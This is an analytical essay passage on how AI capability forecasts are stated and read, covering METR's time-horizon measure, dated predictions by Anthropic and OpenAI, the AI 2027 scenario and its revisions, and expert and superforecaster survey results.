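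Some critics think these limits undermine the measure. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that we can learn "almost nothing" from it about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the people METR timed were too few and too similar to its own staff.

If the sample made every human time twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also be twice as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. Witkin's second objection therefore casts more doubt on the length of the horizons than on their growth rate. It would cast doubt on both if the errors were larger for long tasks, and METR's analysis of noisy times suggests that they may be.

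In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus objects to using time to measure difficulty at all. A task can take a person a long time because it is tedious rather than hard. METR partly avoids this problem by choosing tasks that can't easily be split into separate pieces, so it would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, not as one thousand-hour task. But a task that can't be split can still take a person a long time for reasons that do little to make it harder for a machine.

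The most useful challenge comes from records of real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often its agents completed research tasks on their own:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, OpenAI's agents had a success rate below 50% even on tasks of two to four hours, while METR's update put the best models' time horizon at a work week. Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing.

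OpenAI's percentages support Naam more on the level of the time horizon than on its growth. Putting them into METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, so it doubled about every five months. That rate is a rough calculation from two groups of tasks, but it is not much slower than METR's 3.6 months. Naam's case about growth rests on the 80% horizon, which he says grew far more slowly at OpenAI from June to October than the extrapolations implied. People who want to know when they can leave agents unsupervised should give the 80% horizon more weight.

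### Which caveats survived

Marcus praises the 2025 paper for its careful warnings, but he also says METR's own blog and tweets left them out and claimed far more than the study supported. Readers then went further. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained that many people took the study as confirmation that AI would be able to replace most workers within five years.

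The forecaster Ajeya Cotra kept almost every caveat when she cited METR's measure. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. When Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts already felt "much too conservative". She stated the 50% success rate, the kind of task and the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and warned readers not to take the 12 hours literally. Cotra works at METR, so she knew the measure's problems better than most people who cite it.

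It was reasonable for her to change her mind despite the wide interval. Both models had attempted the same tasks, so an unusually easy selection would have raised both estimates. The evidence that Opus 4.6 was better than Opus 4.5 is therefore stronger than the evidence for either model's exact horizon, even though the lower end of Opus 4.6's interval was close to the five hours or so that METR had estimated for Opus 4.5. If "about a work week" means 40 hours, Astra reached Cotra's 80th percentile with more than three months of the year left, although METR measured it on a different suite.

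Journalists varied more. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gave the interval for Opus 4.6 and quoted METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". But when listing results, Lee wrote that each model "could complete" tasks of a certain length, without giving the 50% success rate. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) explained that the chart was about software, then reported that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. A model that can handle tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as good at anything else. Faisal opened his report on the November update with the work-week figure and no success rate, but immediately added that models still fell short on work requiring judgement.

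Anthropic kept METR's "at least" for Mythos Preview but left out the interval, which makes the phrase sound like a firm minimum. METR avoided this problem in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by giving a range of 75 to 350 minutes and then a point estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes. It judged the model to be a low-risk improvement on earlier ones, and readers could ask whether that judgement would still hold at 350 minutes.

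It is harder to show that anyone acted on the figures. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* said that Wall Street investors were studying the chart, and that companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres "in hopes of continuing the chart's upward trajectory". It said it was perhaps "only a slight exaggeration" that the chart was holding up the global stock market. But those companies also had customers to serve and rivals to beat, and would probably have bought most of the chips without the chart. None of these examples shows that a missing caveat changed a decision.

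## Dates given by AI companies

When AI companies and their leaders give a date for a future AI capability, they may be stating a target, a forecast, an earliest possible date, or a conditional extrapolation. A target is what the company is trying to achieve by that date. A forecast is what the speaker thinks will probably happen by then. An earliest possible date is only the start of a range of possible dates. A conditional extrapolation is what would happen by that date if a trend continued.

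The evidence that would show a statement to be wrong depends on the kind of statement. The table lists six examples, including the probabilities Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave in *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026).

| Date | Statement | Kind | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei: powerful AI "as early as 2026" | Earliest possible date | Almost nothing |
| March 2025 | Anthropic: powerful AI "will be built during this Administration" | Forecast | No powerful AI by January 2029 |
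| March 2025 | Amodei: AI writing 90% of the code in "three to six months" | Forecast | A share below 90% in September 2025 |
| October 2025 | OpenAI: research intern by September 2026, AI researcher by March 2028 | Target | A missed date would be a failure, but not a bad forecast |
| May 2026 | Clark: about 60% by the end of 2028 for a model that can train its successor | Forecast with a probability | No single outcome, though it can be scored |
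| June 2026 | Anthropic: weeks-long tasks in 2027 "if this trend holds" | Conditional extrapolation | The trend holds, but models can't do such tasks |

### Anthropic's dates for powerful AI

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* reported both the early date and the caveat, but Anthropic staff later left out one of the two.

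On 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) wrote in AI policy advice to the White House that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the introduction to the same document, it made the much stronger claim that the technology "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. In a summary on its website, Anthropic then wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and attributed this expectation to Amodei's essay, where 2026 had been only an early possibility.

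Four days after the submission, Amodei spoke at a think tank in Washington. In the transcript, Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said he expected models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in two to four years, with "70 or 80 percent confidence". A policymaker who relied on the website would have planned for early 2027, the very start of the range Amodei gave in his talk.

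Amodei has since become less confident, at least in his numbers. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel early in 2026, he gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving within ten years, but called one to three years a "hunch" and "more like a 50/50 thing" (Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). Three years from then is early 2029, almost the same deadline as the four years he had mentioned in March 2025, so his stated chance of powerful AI arriving by then had fallen from 70–80% to about 50%. Yet he had just published an essay that gave it a "very strong chance" of arriving in the next few years. He may have been speaking loosely both times, in which case readers can learn little from either number.

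The dates on Anthropic's website have not yet passed. Amodei told Patel it was "very clear" that powerful AI did not exist at the time of the interview.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, Altman said that OpenAI aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal" (*OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East).

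Some reporters treated the target as a forecast. The Information called it a "very specific prediction" by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A target suggests that a company thinks success is possible, but not how likely. A company might set a date it has a 30% chance of meeting in order to push its staff, and "we may totally fail" is compatible with a 30% or an 80% chance of success.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had reached the first goal, a research intern. It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Six months earlier, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) had described the intern as handling tasks that would take a person a few days, so OpenAI did not invent the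 definition to fit its results. But the definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have.

Much of OpenAI's evidence was about how heavily its researchers used AI agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends all night on a failed experiment also raises the figure.

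Success rates are closer to what the definition requires. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Those tasks are also several times shorter than a "few days" of work.

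Applying METR's formula to the unaided success rates for October in OpenAI's November update gives a success rate of about 18% on a task of three working days. This rough extrapolation suggests that the September system would usually have failed such a task if left alone, though agents would do better with help.

The improvement in those rates since March may also overstate the agents' progress. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, and monitoring grew from 20% to 40% of the tasks,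 the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 47% with no change in either rate.

Whether OpenAI met its goal depends mostly on what "can" means. The claim is plausible if the system only has to complete some multi-day tasks with a researcher's help, which human interns also need. If it has to complete most of them alone, OpenAI's own figures suggest it missed the goal. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that, in the November update, agents still had trouble with research judgement and planning experiments, and work that looked finished could need substantial correction.

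OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and announced the result. It cited no outside check and described its measurement efforts as "still preliminary". Gear Live (2026) compared the announcement to a company grading its own homework. A fairer test would have used multi-day tasks, a pass mark that OpenAI had published in advance, and outside judges.

In TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, Altman explains that OpenAI wants to define what an automated researcher means "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI", or artificial general intelligence. A narrower definition should be easier to test, but it will help outsiders judge whether OpenAI has met its 2028 goal only if the company publishes it, with a pass mark, well before March 2028, which it still has time to do.

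### 90% of whose code?

In the same March 2025 talk in which he estimated that powerful AI was two to four years away, Amodei said the world was not far from one in which "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", adding, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He said AI "may" be writing essentially all code within twelve months. Fortune (2025) reported the first forecast about code as 90% of "all the code produced" and left out "I think".

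The forecast came due on 10 September 2025 at the latest. The verdict depends on which code counts:

| Code counted | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All code in the world | Amodei later claimed success only "at some places" | Almost certainly wrong |
| All of Anthropic's code, including scripts and experiments | Anthropic's leaders estimated 90% or more | Plausible, but the date is uncertain |
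| Code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase | Over 80% in May 2026 | Not shown |

Anthropic makes one of the leading coding tools and uses it heavily. If its measured share was only somewhat above 80% in May 2026, the worldwide share is very unlikely to have reached 90% eight months earlier.

The result for Anthropic alone is less clear. In January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for the company's products. In June, Anthropic explained that its leaders' higher estimate included scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covered only merged lines that it could attribute to Claude. The 80% figure may leave out some of Claude's work, and it counts automatically generated code as not written by Claude. Neither figure shows the share in September 2025.

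If "I think" meant 75%, the midpoint of the confidence Amodei gave for powerful AI in the same talk, the forecast's Brier score would be 0.06 counting only Anthropic's code, provided the estimate was true by the deadline, and 0.56 counting the world's code. The prediction about "essentially all" code came due in March 2026. Anthropic's later figure of just over 80% falls short of that, but Amodei said only that it "may" happen, so the shortfall doesn't prove him wrong.

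Amodei told Patel that the 90% forecast had come true "at least at some places", but called it "a very weak criterion". He complained that people thought he meant companies would need 90% fewer software engineers. Writing 90% of the lines of code is much easier than doing 90% of an engineer's work, which includes testing features and setting up computing systems. Patel made a similar point about compilers, which turn human-written code into machine instructions. They write every line that a computer runs, but nobody measures productivity that way.

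Amodei estimated that coding models were making work at Anthropic only about 15–20% faster overall in early 2026, when they were supposedly writing 90% of its code. An employer who based staffing on the code forecast would have greatly overestimated the speedup.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

The earlier part of Anthropic's June 2026 extrapolation can already be checked. Anthropic said that if the trend held, tasks that take a skilled person days "could come into range this year". METR's November estimate of about a work week fits that description, at least for tasks with answers a computer can check. But Anthropic overstated the trend by describing it as the length of task that models can "reliably" complete, which a footnote defined as 50% reliability.

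The forecast of weeks-long tasks in 2027 is harder to prove wrong because it depends on progress continuing. Anthropic listed possible causes of a stall, including shortages of energy or chips and the possibility that training larger models isn't enough to produce good research judgement. It considered a stall unlikely, so a stall would count against that assessment even if it didn't disprove the extrapolation.

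Clark's forecast is the easiest of the six to score. He gave about a 60% chance that a frontier model would be able to train its own successor, without human involvement, by the end of 2028. He gave 30% for 2027 and did not expect it in 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) included the 60% probability when it reported the forecast in May. The Brier score for his 60% forecast will be 0.16 if the event happens by the deadline and 0.36 if it doesn't.

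The two probabilities also let readers check Clark's consistency a year before the final deadline. If 30% is the chance of success by the end of 2027, the other 30 points of his 60% belong to 2028. If 2027 passes without success, he should lower his forecast from 60% to about 43% (30/70), unless he has seen new evidence.

Clark's forecast would first need a firmer definition of the event it predicts. He describes it once as a system that "could plausibly" build its successor and elsewhere as a model that is able to train one. Experts could agree that a system "could plausibly" build its successor without anyone testing whether it can. Clark also expects a demonstration with a weaker model within a year or two, which people could mistake for the event he forecast.

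If what Clark forecasts doesn't happen by the end of 2028, confidence in current methods should fall. He writes that a miss will have revealed "some fundamental deficiency" in them that people will have to fix, but that goes too far. His own forecast gives a 40% chance of no success by then, and a one-year delay in building data centres could produce the same result.

### Why companies publish dates

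OpenAI says it publishes its goals because the public has an interest in knowing them. In September it added that it wanted to encourage other companies to disclose their progress and to help develop shared measurement standards. Anthropic used its dates to argue that governments needed to prepare quickly. If the companies believe their own forecasts, these are good reasons to publish them.

Early dates also help the companies commercially. OpenAI announced its goals around the time it finished converting to a public benefit corporation. *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman* (Shah, 2025) noted that the conversion opened new ways to raise capital. OpenAI was also planning to spend $1.4 trillion on computing. In the submission that predicted powerful AI by January 2029, Anthropic asked the government to support 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry and to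 adopt AI across federal agencies. Both requests are more persuasive if powerful AI is close.

Caveats limit what a company loses if an early date proves wrong. Altman could claim success if OpenAI built the intern on time, and point to his warning that "we may totally fail" if it didn't. Companies also use caveats for legal reasons, as in the warnings to investors in Anthropic's share prospectus. But caveats don't fully protect a leader's reputation. In March 2025, Amodei said that people might spend the next ten years laughing at him if progress stopped.

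Companies can't control which of their caveats others repeat. When Anthropic published its June extrapolation, it wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and that it expected to pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The headline of *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) included the claim that Anthropic "urges a global pause on development".

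Incentives don't show that a date is insincere, but they are a reason to look for better evidence. Spending is more informative, because a company that orders computing capacity for an early date can lose a lot of money if the date is wrong.

### What the uncertainty changed

Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying more computing capacity if powerful AI might be only a year or two away. Amodei answered that it was too risky to be wrong about the timing, because Anthropic had to order data centres one or two years ahead. Its annual revenue was running at about $10 billion at the start of 2026, after growing roughly tenfold each year. Two more years at that rate would bring it to $1 trillion, but if Anthropic committed to $1 trillion of computing a year and earned only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt.

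Amodei said Anthropic had therefore bought enough to support revenue in the hundreds of billions, and accepted that it might have to turn customers away. The reasoning is sound. Suppose revenue is equally likely to reach $1 trillion or, if growth comes a year late, $100 billion. The average is $550 billion, but a company that committed to spending that much would have a 50% chance of ruin, so it should plan for revenue nearer $100 billion.

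This is the clearest case of a company's stated uncertainty about dates changing its plans, but it rests on Amodei's own account, and he declined to say how much Anthropic was spending. He was less certain about revenue than about the technology, and thought revenue might take one to five years to reach trillions after powerful AI arrived. Patel remarked that Anthropic's plans seemed equally suited to someone who thought such revenue was ten years away. Amodei disagreed and argued that the industry as a whole was building roughly the capacity his forecast implied. The caution he described was meant to keep Anthropic from going bankrupt and did not concern the safety of its models.

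At OpenAI, the target seems to have influenced research more than the caveat did. Heaven reports that the automated researcher had become the company's "North Star", bringing together its work on reasoning, agents and how models work internally. There is no public sign that OpenAI made different plans in case it "totally" failed.

The evidence on hiring is no stronger. OpenAI's researchers recorded 77% more time on safety and alignment in September 2026 than in January, through new hires and transfers. OpenAI says this growth sped up after its response to the Hugging Face break-in, which suggests that the break-in influenced staffing more than doubt about dates did.

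OpenAI's doubts about Astra's safety changed how it used its computing power. In the week after it said that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the computing it assigned to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%. Computing for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the reduction. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the combined total, which fell by only about 2%.

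## AI 2027 and the expert panels

Forecasters outside the AI companies usually publish medians, intervals and definitions, which should be clearer to readers than phrases like "as early as". Even so, *AI 2027*, one of the best-known of these forecasts, became famous for a single date, 2027. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published it in April 2025 as a story in which AI systems learn to do the coding behind AI research in 2027 and soon far surpass people. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031.

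### One story and many dates

A forecast assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes, while a scenario follows a single path that becomes less likely with each added detail. If a scenario contains ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%.

In the AXRP podcast interview *50 – Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the authors chose what they thought most likely for the main points, such as timing and government involvement. They then filled in details they knew were improbable, such as the exact goals the AI systems would develop.

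The most likely year can be much earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to 2026, 16% to 2027, 13% to 2028 and 11% to 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later years. The most likely year, or mode, is 2027. The median is the end of 2029, and the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is 26%.

Co-author Scott Alexander explained the choice of year in *Introducing AI 2027*, his launch post on Astral Codex Ten. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept 2027 because it was still his mode, and "because it would be annoying to change". Alexander and others on the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", a caveat the title omits. The 80th percentile implies about a 20% chance that AI progresses at least that quickly.

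The actual forecast was in a companion document. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, predicted when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder". By their definition, the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch answered the same question:

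| Forecaster | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| FutureSearch | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

The medians are five years apart, but the intervals start within a year of each other. Even FutureSearch's interval implied roughly a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by 2027. Under the cost–loss rule, a planner with a 5% threshold should have prepared for 2027 given any of the three forecasts.

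### titotal's critique and the reply

Lifland and Jurkovic based their forecasts partly on two models. One extrapolated METR's time horizons to the length needed for a superhuman coder. The other estimated when AI would reach the top scores on a set of research engineering tasks, then added time for AI to gain the skills those tasks leave out. In 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of both.

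Much of the argument was about the shape of the growth curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance to steady doubling and another 45% to faster growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon started at 15 minutes, with an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland's central estimate of the required horizon was 10 years, or about 20,000 working hours, which is roughly 16 doublings from the starting point.

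With steady doubling, that takes about 73 months from March 2025, until spring 2031. With shrinking doubling times, it takes about 37 months, until spring 2028. Both figures leave out the models' other adjustments, such as the time needed to make the agents cheaper. On the faster curve, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, and starting from 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes delays the result by only about four months. METR's measurement therefore has very little influence on the date, which depends mostly on the assumed curve. That assumption is based on a few data points and an argument about how skills generalise.

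Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledged some mistakes and unclear explanations, promised to fix most of them and paid titotal $500. They did not accept that the model was too unpolished to publish, and they thought its main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were "a serious possibility", still held. Sherman Kent's colleagues had read that phrase as anything from 20% to 80%. The critique hardly affects the conclusion if the phrase means 10%, since FutureSearch reached a similar figure even though its forecast had later dates. If it means 50%, the conclusion depends heavily on the disputed curve.

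The corrections made the forecasts later. In July 2025, Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, citing corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. In December, the authors disclosed a coding error that had made one model's median about nine months too early. Eight months after most readers had seen the forecast, they also added a disclaimer that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

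Lifland had allowed for such errors from the start. His medians for a superhuman coder from the two models were 2027 and 2028, but he published 2030, partly because the models might be wrong or incomplete. His doubts therefore changed the published number. With only a disclaimer, readers would have had to adjust it themselves.

### How the medians moved

The AI 2027 authors later replaced the superhuman coder with a slightly easier milestone, the Automated Coder. An AI company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. They define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

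| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo: Automated Coder | Lifland: Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: AGI | Lifland: AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | – | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Changes to the model explain much of the move to later dates. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, reported that improvements since *AI 2027* had moved its median for full coding automation three to five years later. Most of that shift came from a better account of how AI speeds up AI research.

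Newspapers made the delay look larger than it was. The Guardian reported in January 2026 that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project objected that several newspapers had compared the old mode, 2027, with new medians. That comparison made Kokotajlo's date for AGI appear to have moved back by more than three years, but his median had moved by about two and a half. Journalists also attributed settings on the group's website to Kokotajlo, when they reflected Lifland's views. The group accepted part of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently.

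Specialists made a similar mistake. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, although they cited the post in which his group corrected the newspapers. His median had been 2028 since February 2025 and had reached the end of 2029 by August.

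The medians then moved back toward earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave METR's faster recent trend and the success of coding agents as reasons. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80%-success time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With his assumed doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

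In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly earlier dates again and introduced a new method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 would then take about 21 months to grow from 1 to 19, which gives a date of May 2028.

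The date depends heavily on how much AI helps today. Kokotajlo treated an uplift of 1.04, from a METR study, as something like a lower bound, while Anthropic's staff had estimated their own uplift at 4. With his other two numbers unchanged, 1.04 gives spring 2030 and 4 gives autumn 2027. METR thought its figure was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff probably overestimated their uplift.

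Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the group's full model was too confident. It gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he reduced these to 60% and 80%.

All the August forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. The authors admitted that they had not been clear about this. Their documents implied that they had allowed for government intervention and other slowdowns, but some authors had assumed none. If there were instead a 30% chance that regulation or a pause would delay the Automated Coder beyond January 2030, Halstead's 60% would fall to 42% and his median would move past that date, although he would not have changed his mind about the technology.

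### Grading the scenario

A detailed story is easier to check against events than a vague forecast. In April 2026, the authors estimated that AI was progressing about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which would put the Automated Coder in 2028. In August they estimated 70–90%. At 75%, the figure Kokotajlo used, the date would be mid-2027, and at 60%, early 2028.

The rise from 65% to 75% does not necessarily mean that progress sped up, because the authors had also dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing. They were grading their own work and had to choose which measures to include and how to average them. Kokotajlo seems to have given the result little weight, since it led him to move his forecast for the Automated Coder earlier by only one month.

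The authors thought their section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was accurate. Their worst numerical error was about how prominent AI would become in public opinion, although they thought they may have chosen a poor survey to measure it. They had also expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, and saw no sign that it had. AI had sped up research less than in the scenario, which they attributed partly to having overestimated the speedup at the starting point.

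FutureSearch's forecasters found the AI 2027 scenario far-fetched, and expected research bottlenecks, the companies' commercial incentives and government intervention to slow progress. A year later, FutureSearch wrote that many of the scenario's predictions seemed "scarily close to our reality", and began revising its own forecasts. Even if the scenario is right about what companies will build, it could still be wrong about how much those obstacles will delay the later stages.

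### What the experts' 2050 means

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a large panel of AI experts. It also surveys superforecasters, people with unusually good records of forecasting on short-term questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported a median date for AGI of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

These dates apply only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. If we treat the two medians as one person's forecast, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 80% × 50%, or 40%. Reporting a 50% chance by 2050 without the condition therefore makes the forecast sound more confident than it is. The unconditional median would be the year by which the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (50% ÷ 80%), which must be after 2050.

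Dropping the definition of AGI has the opposite effect, because it makes large changes sound further away. To count as AGI, an AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that did so in 95 of 100 such occupations would not qualify, though it could transform most office work. In the panel's first results, from 2025, the median expert expected AI's effects by 2040 to be comparable to those of a "technology of the century". An official who hears "2050" and postpones a retraining scheme until the 2040s has misunderstood the panel's forecast.

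Differences in definition do not explain most of the gap between the panel and Kokotajlo, whose median was about 20 years earlier. His definition is also very demanding, since it requires AGI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The institute's requirement that most of the panel agree could account for some of the gap, as could slowdowns that his group's latest forecasts exclude.

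Most of the remaining difference between forecasts is probably real disagreement about how AI will develop. Sarma and colleagues identify two questions that divide forecasters: whether larger versions of current systems will be enough for AGI, and whether AI that automates AI research will sharply accelerate progress. Forecasters who answer yes to both expect AGI by the early 2030s.

### How the question changes the answer

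Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. By July 2026, the site listed October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for "weakly general AI", and a headline could attribute either date to Metaculus.

A long run of revisions in one direction should worry forecasters. Anyone who expects next year's median to be earlier than this year's already has a reason to move this year's earlier. New evidence can reasonably shift forecasts the same way several times in a row, as the release of much stronger models may have done. But when the median moves 37 years in about six years, the original forecasters were probably too sure that AGI was far off. The group of people answering may also have changed over that time.

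The research group AI Impacts found much larger effects of wording when it surveyed AI researchers about two related milestones:

| Milestone | Median in the 2022 survey | Median in the 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| All occupations can be fully automated | 2164 | 2116 |

If machines can outperform people at every task, it should be possible to automate every occupation, yet the 2023 median dates for these two milestones are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires businesses to deploy the technology. But the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Respondents may have ignored this instruction, or the word "occupation" may have made them think of particular jobs that seem hard to automate. Either way, neither date reliably summarizes what AI researchers believe.

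Definitions are also easy to lose when people summarise surveys. In their summary, Sarma and colleagues describe the first milestone as outperforming people at every task. In a later chapter, they describe it as carrying out most professions as well as a typical person, which is much easier.

They report that, even with one definition, a question's framing can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. A survey can fix the date and ask for a probability ("How likely is this by 2100?") or fix the probability and ask for a date ("By what year is this 90% likely?"). *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) used both framings in a survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults. It asked when an AI would have subjective experience, meaning the ability to feel and perceive, which is a separate question from AGI.

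Researchers who received a fixed date gave a median chance of 70% by 2100, while those who received a fixed probability gave 2100 as the year when the chance would reach 90%. The two question formats produced a larger difference among the public, who answered 60% by 2100 with a fixed date but 90% by 2075 with a fixed probability. People who had to name a year could not answer "never", which may have made their dates earlier.

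Dreksler and colleagues then worked out the full range of dates that each person's answers implied, and found that the median dates did not differ significantly between the two framings. Framing may still have an effect, but the result suggests that surveys should ask for several points and publish more than one. Preparing for unlikely early dates requires the probabilities at the ends of the range, where the raw answers differed most.

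### What resolved questions can show

Researchers can't yet score forecasts of AGI, so they look at forecasts on questions that already have answers. The median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel was that the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult competitive programming problems, would be 14%. The actual score was 33%. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

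Judging calibration requires an expert's forecast intervals on many questions, so a large miss does not by itself show poor calibration. If an expert gave a median of 14% and a 10% chance of a score above 35%, the actual score of 33% was surprising but within the stated range. If the expert gave only a 1% chance of a score above 20%, the forecast was badly overconfident.

The questions also have to be reasonably independent. Suppose a panel forecasts ten benchmarks and every result comes in above its median. If the results were independent, this would happen to a well-calibrated panel about once in a thousand times. But all ten depend on the general pace of AI progress. If that pace alone decided whether results landed high or low, a well-calibrated panel would see all ten come in high half the time. Real benchmarks fall between these extremes, so ten high results in one year may be little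 more evidence of poor calibration than one or two independent ones.

Forecasting misses in different years are better evidence of a consistent bias. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which both AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress on benchmarks. Lifland wrote in July 2022 that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" progress on two well-known tests, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge. Together with the LiveCodeBench result, these misses suggest that forecasters tend to expect test scores to rise too slowly.

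Experts' tendency to underestimate progress on benchmarks may not extend to AI's practical effects. *AI 2027* overestimated how much AI would speed up research. Sarma and colleagues also describe a METR trial in which experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster, when they were 19% slower. An official who moved every forecast of job losses to an earlier date because experts had underestimated benchmark progress would be assuming that the same error applied to both.

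### Planning for a range of dates

Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND, advise planners to ask how to prepare for a range of possible futures instead of when AGI will arrive. They want governments to prepare for the early arrival of AGI as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is.

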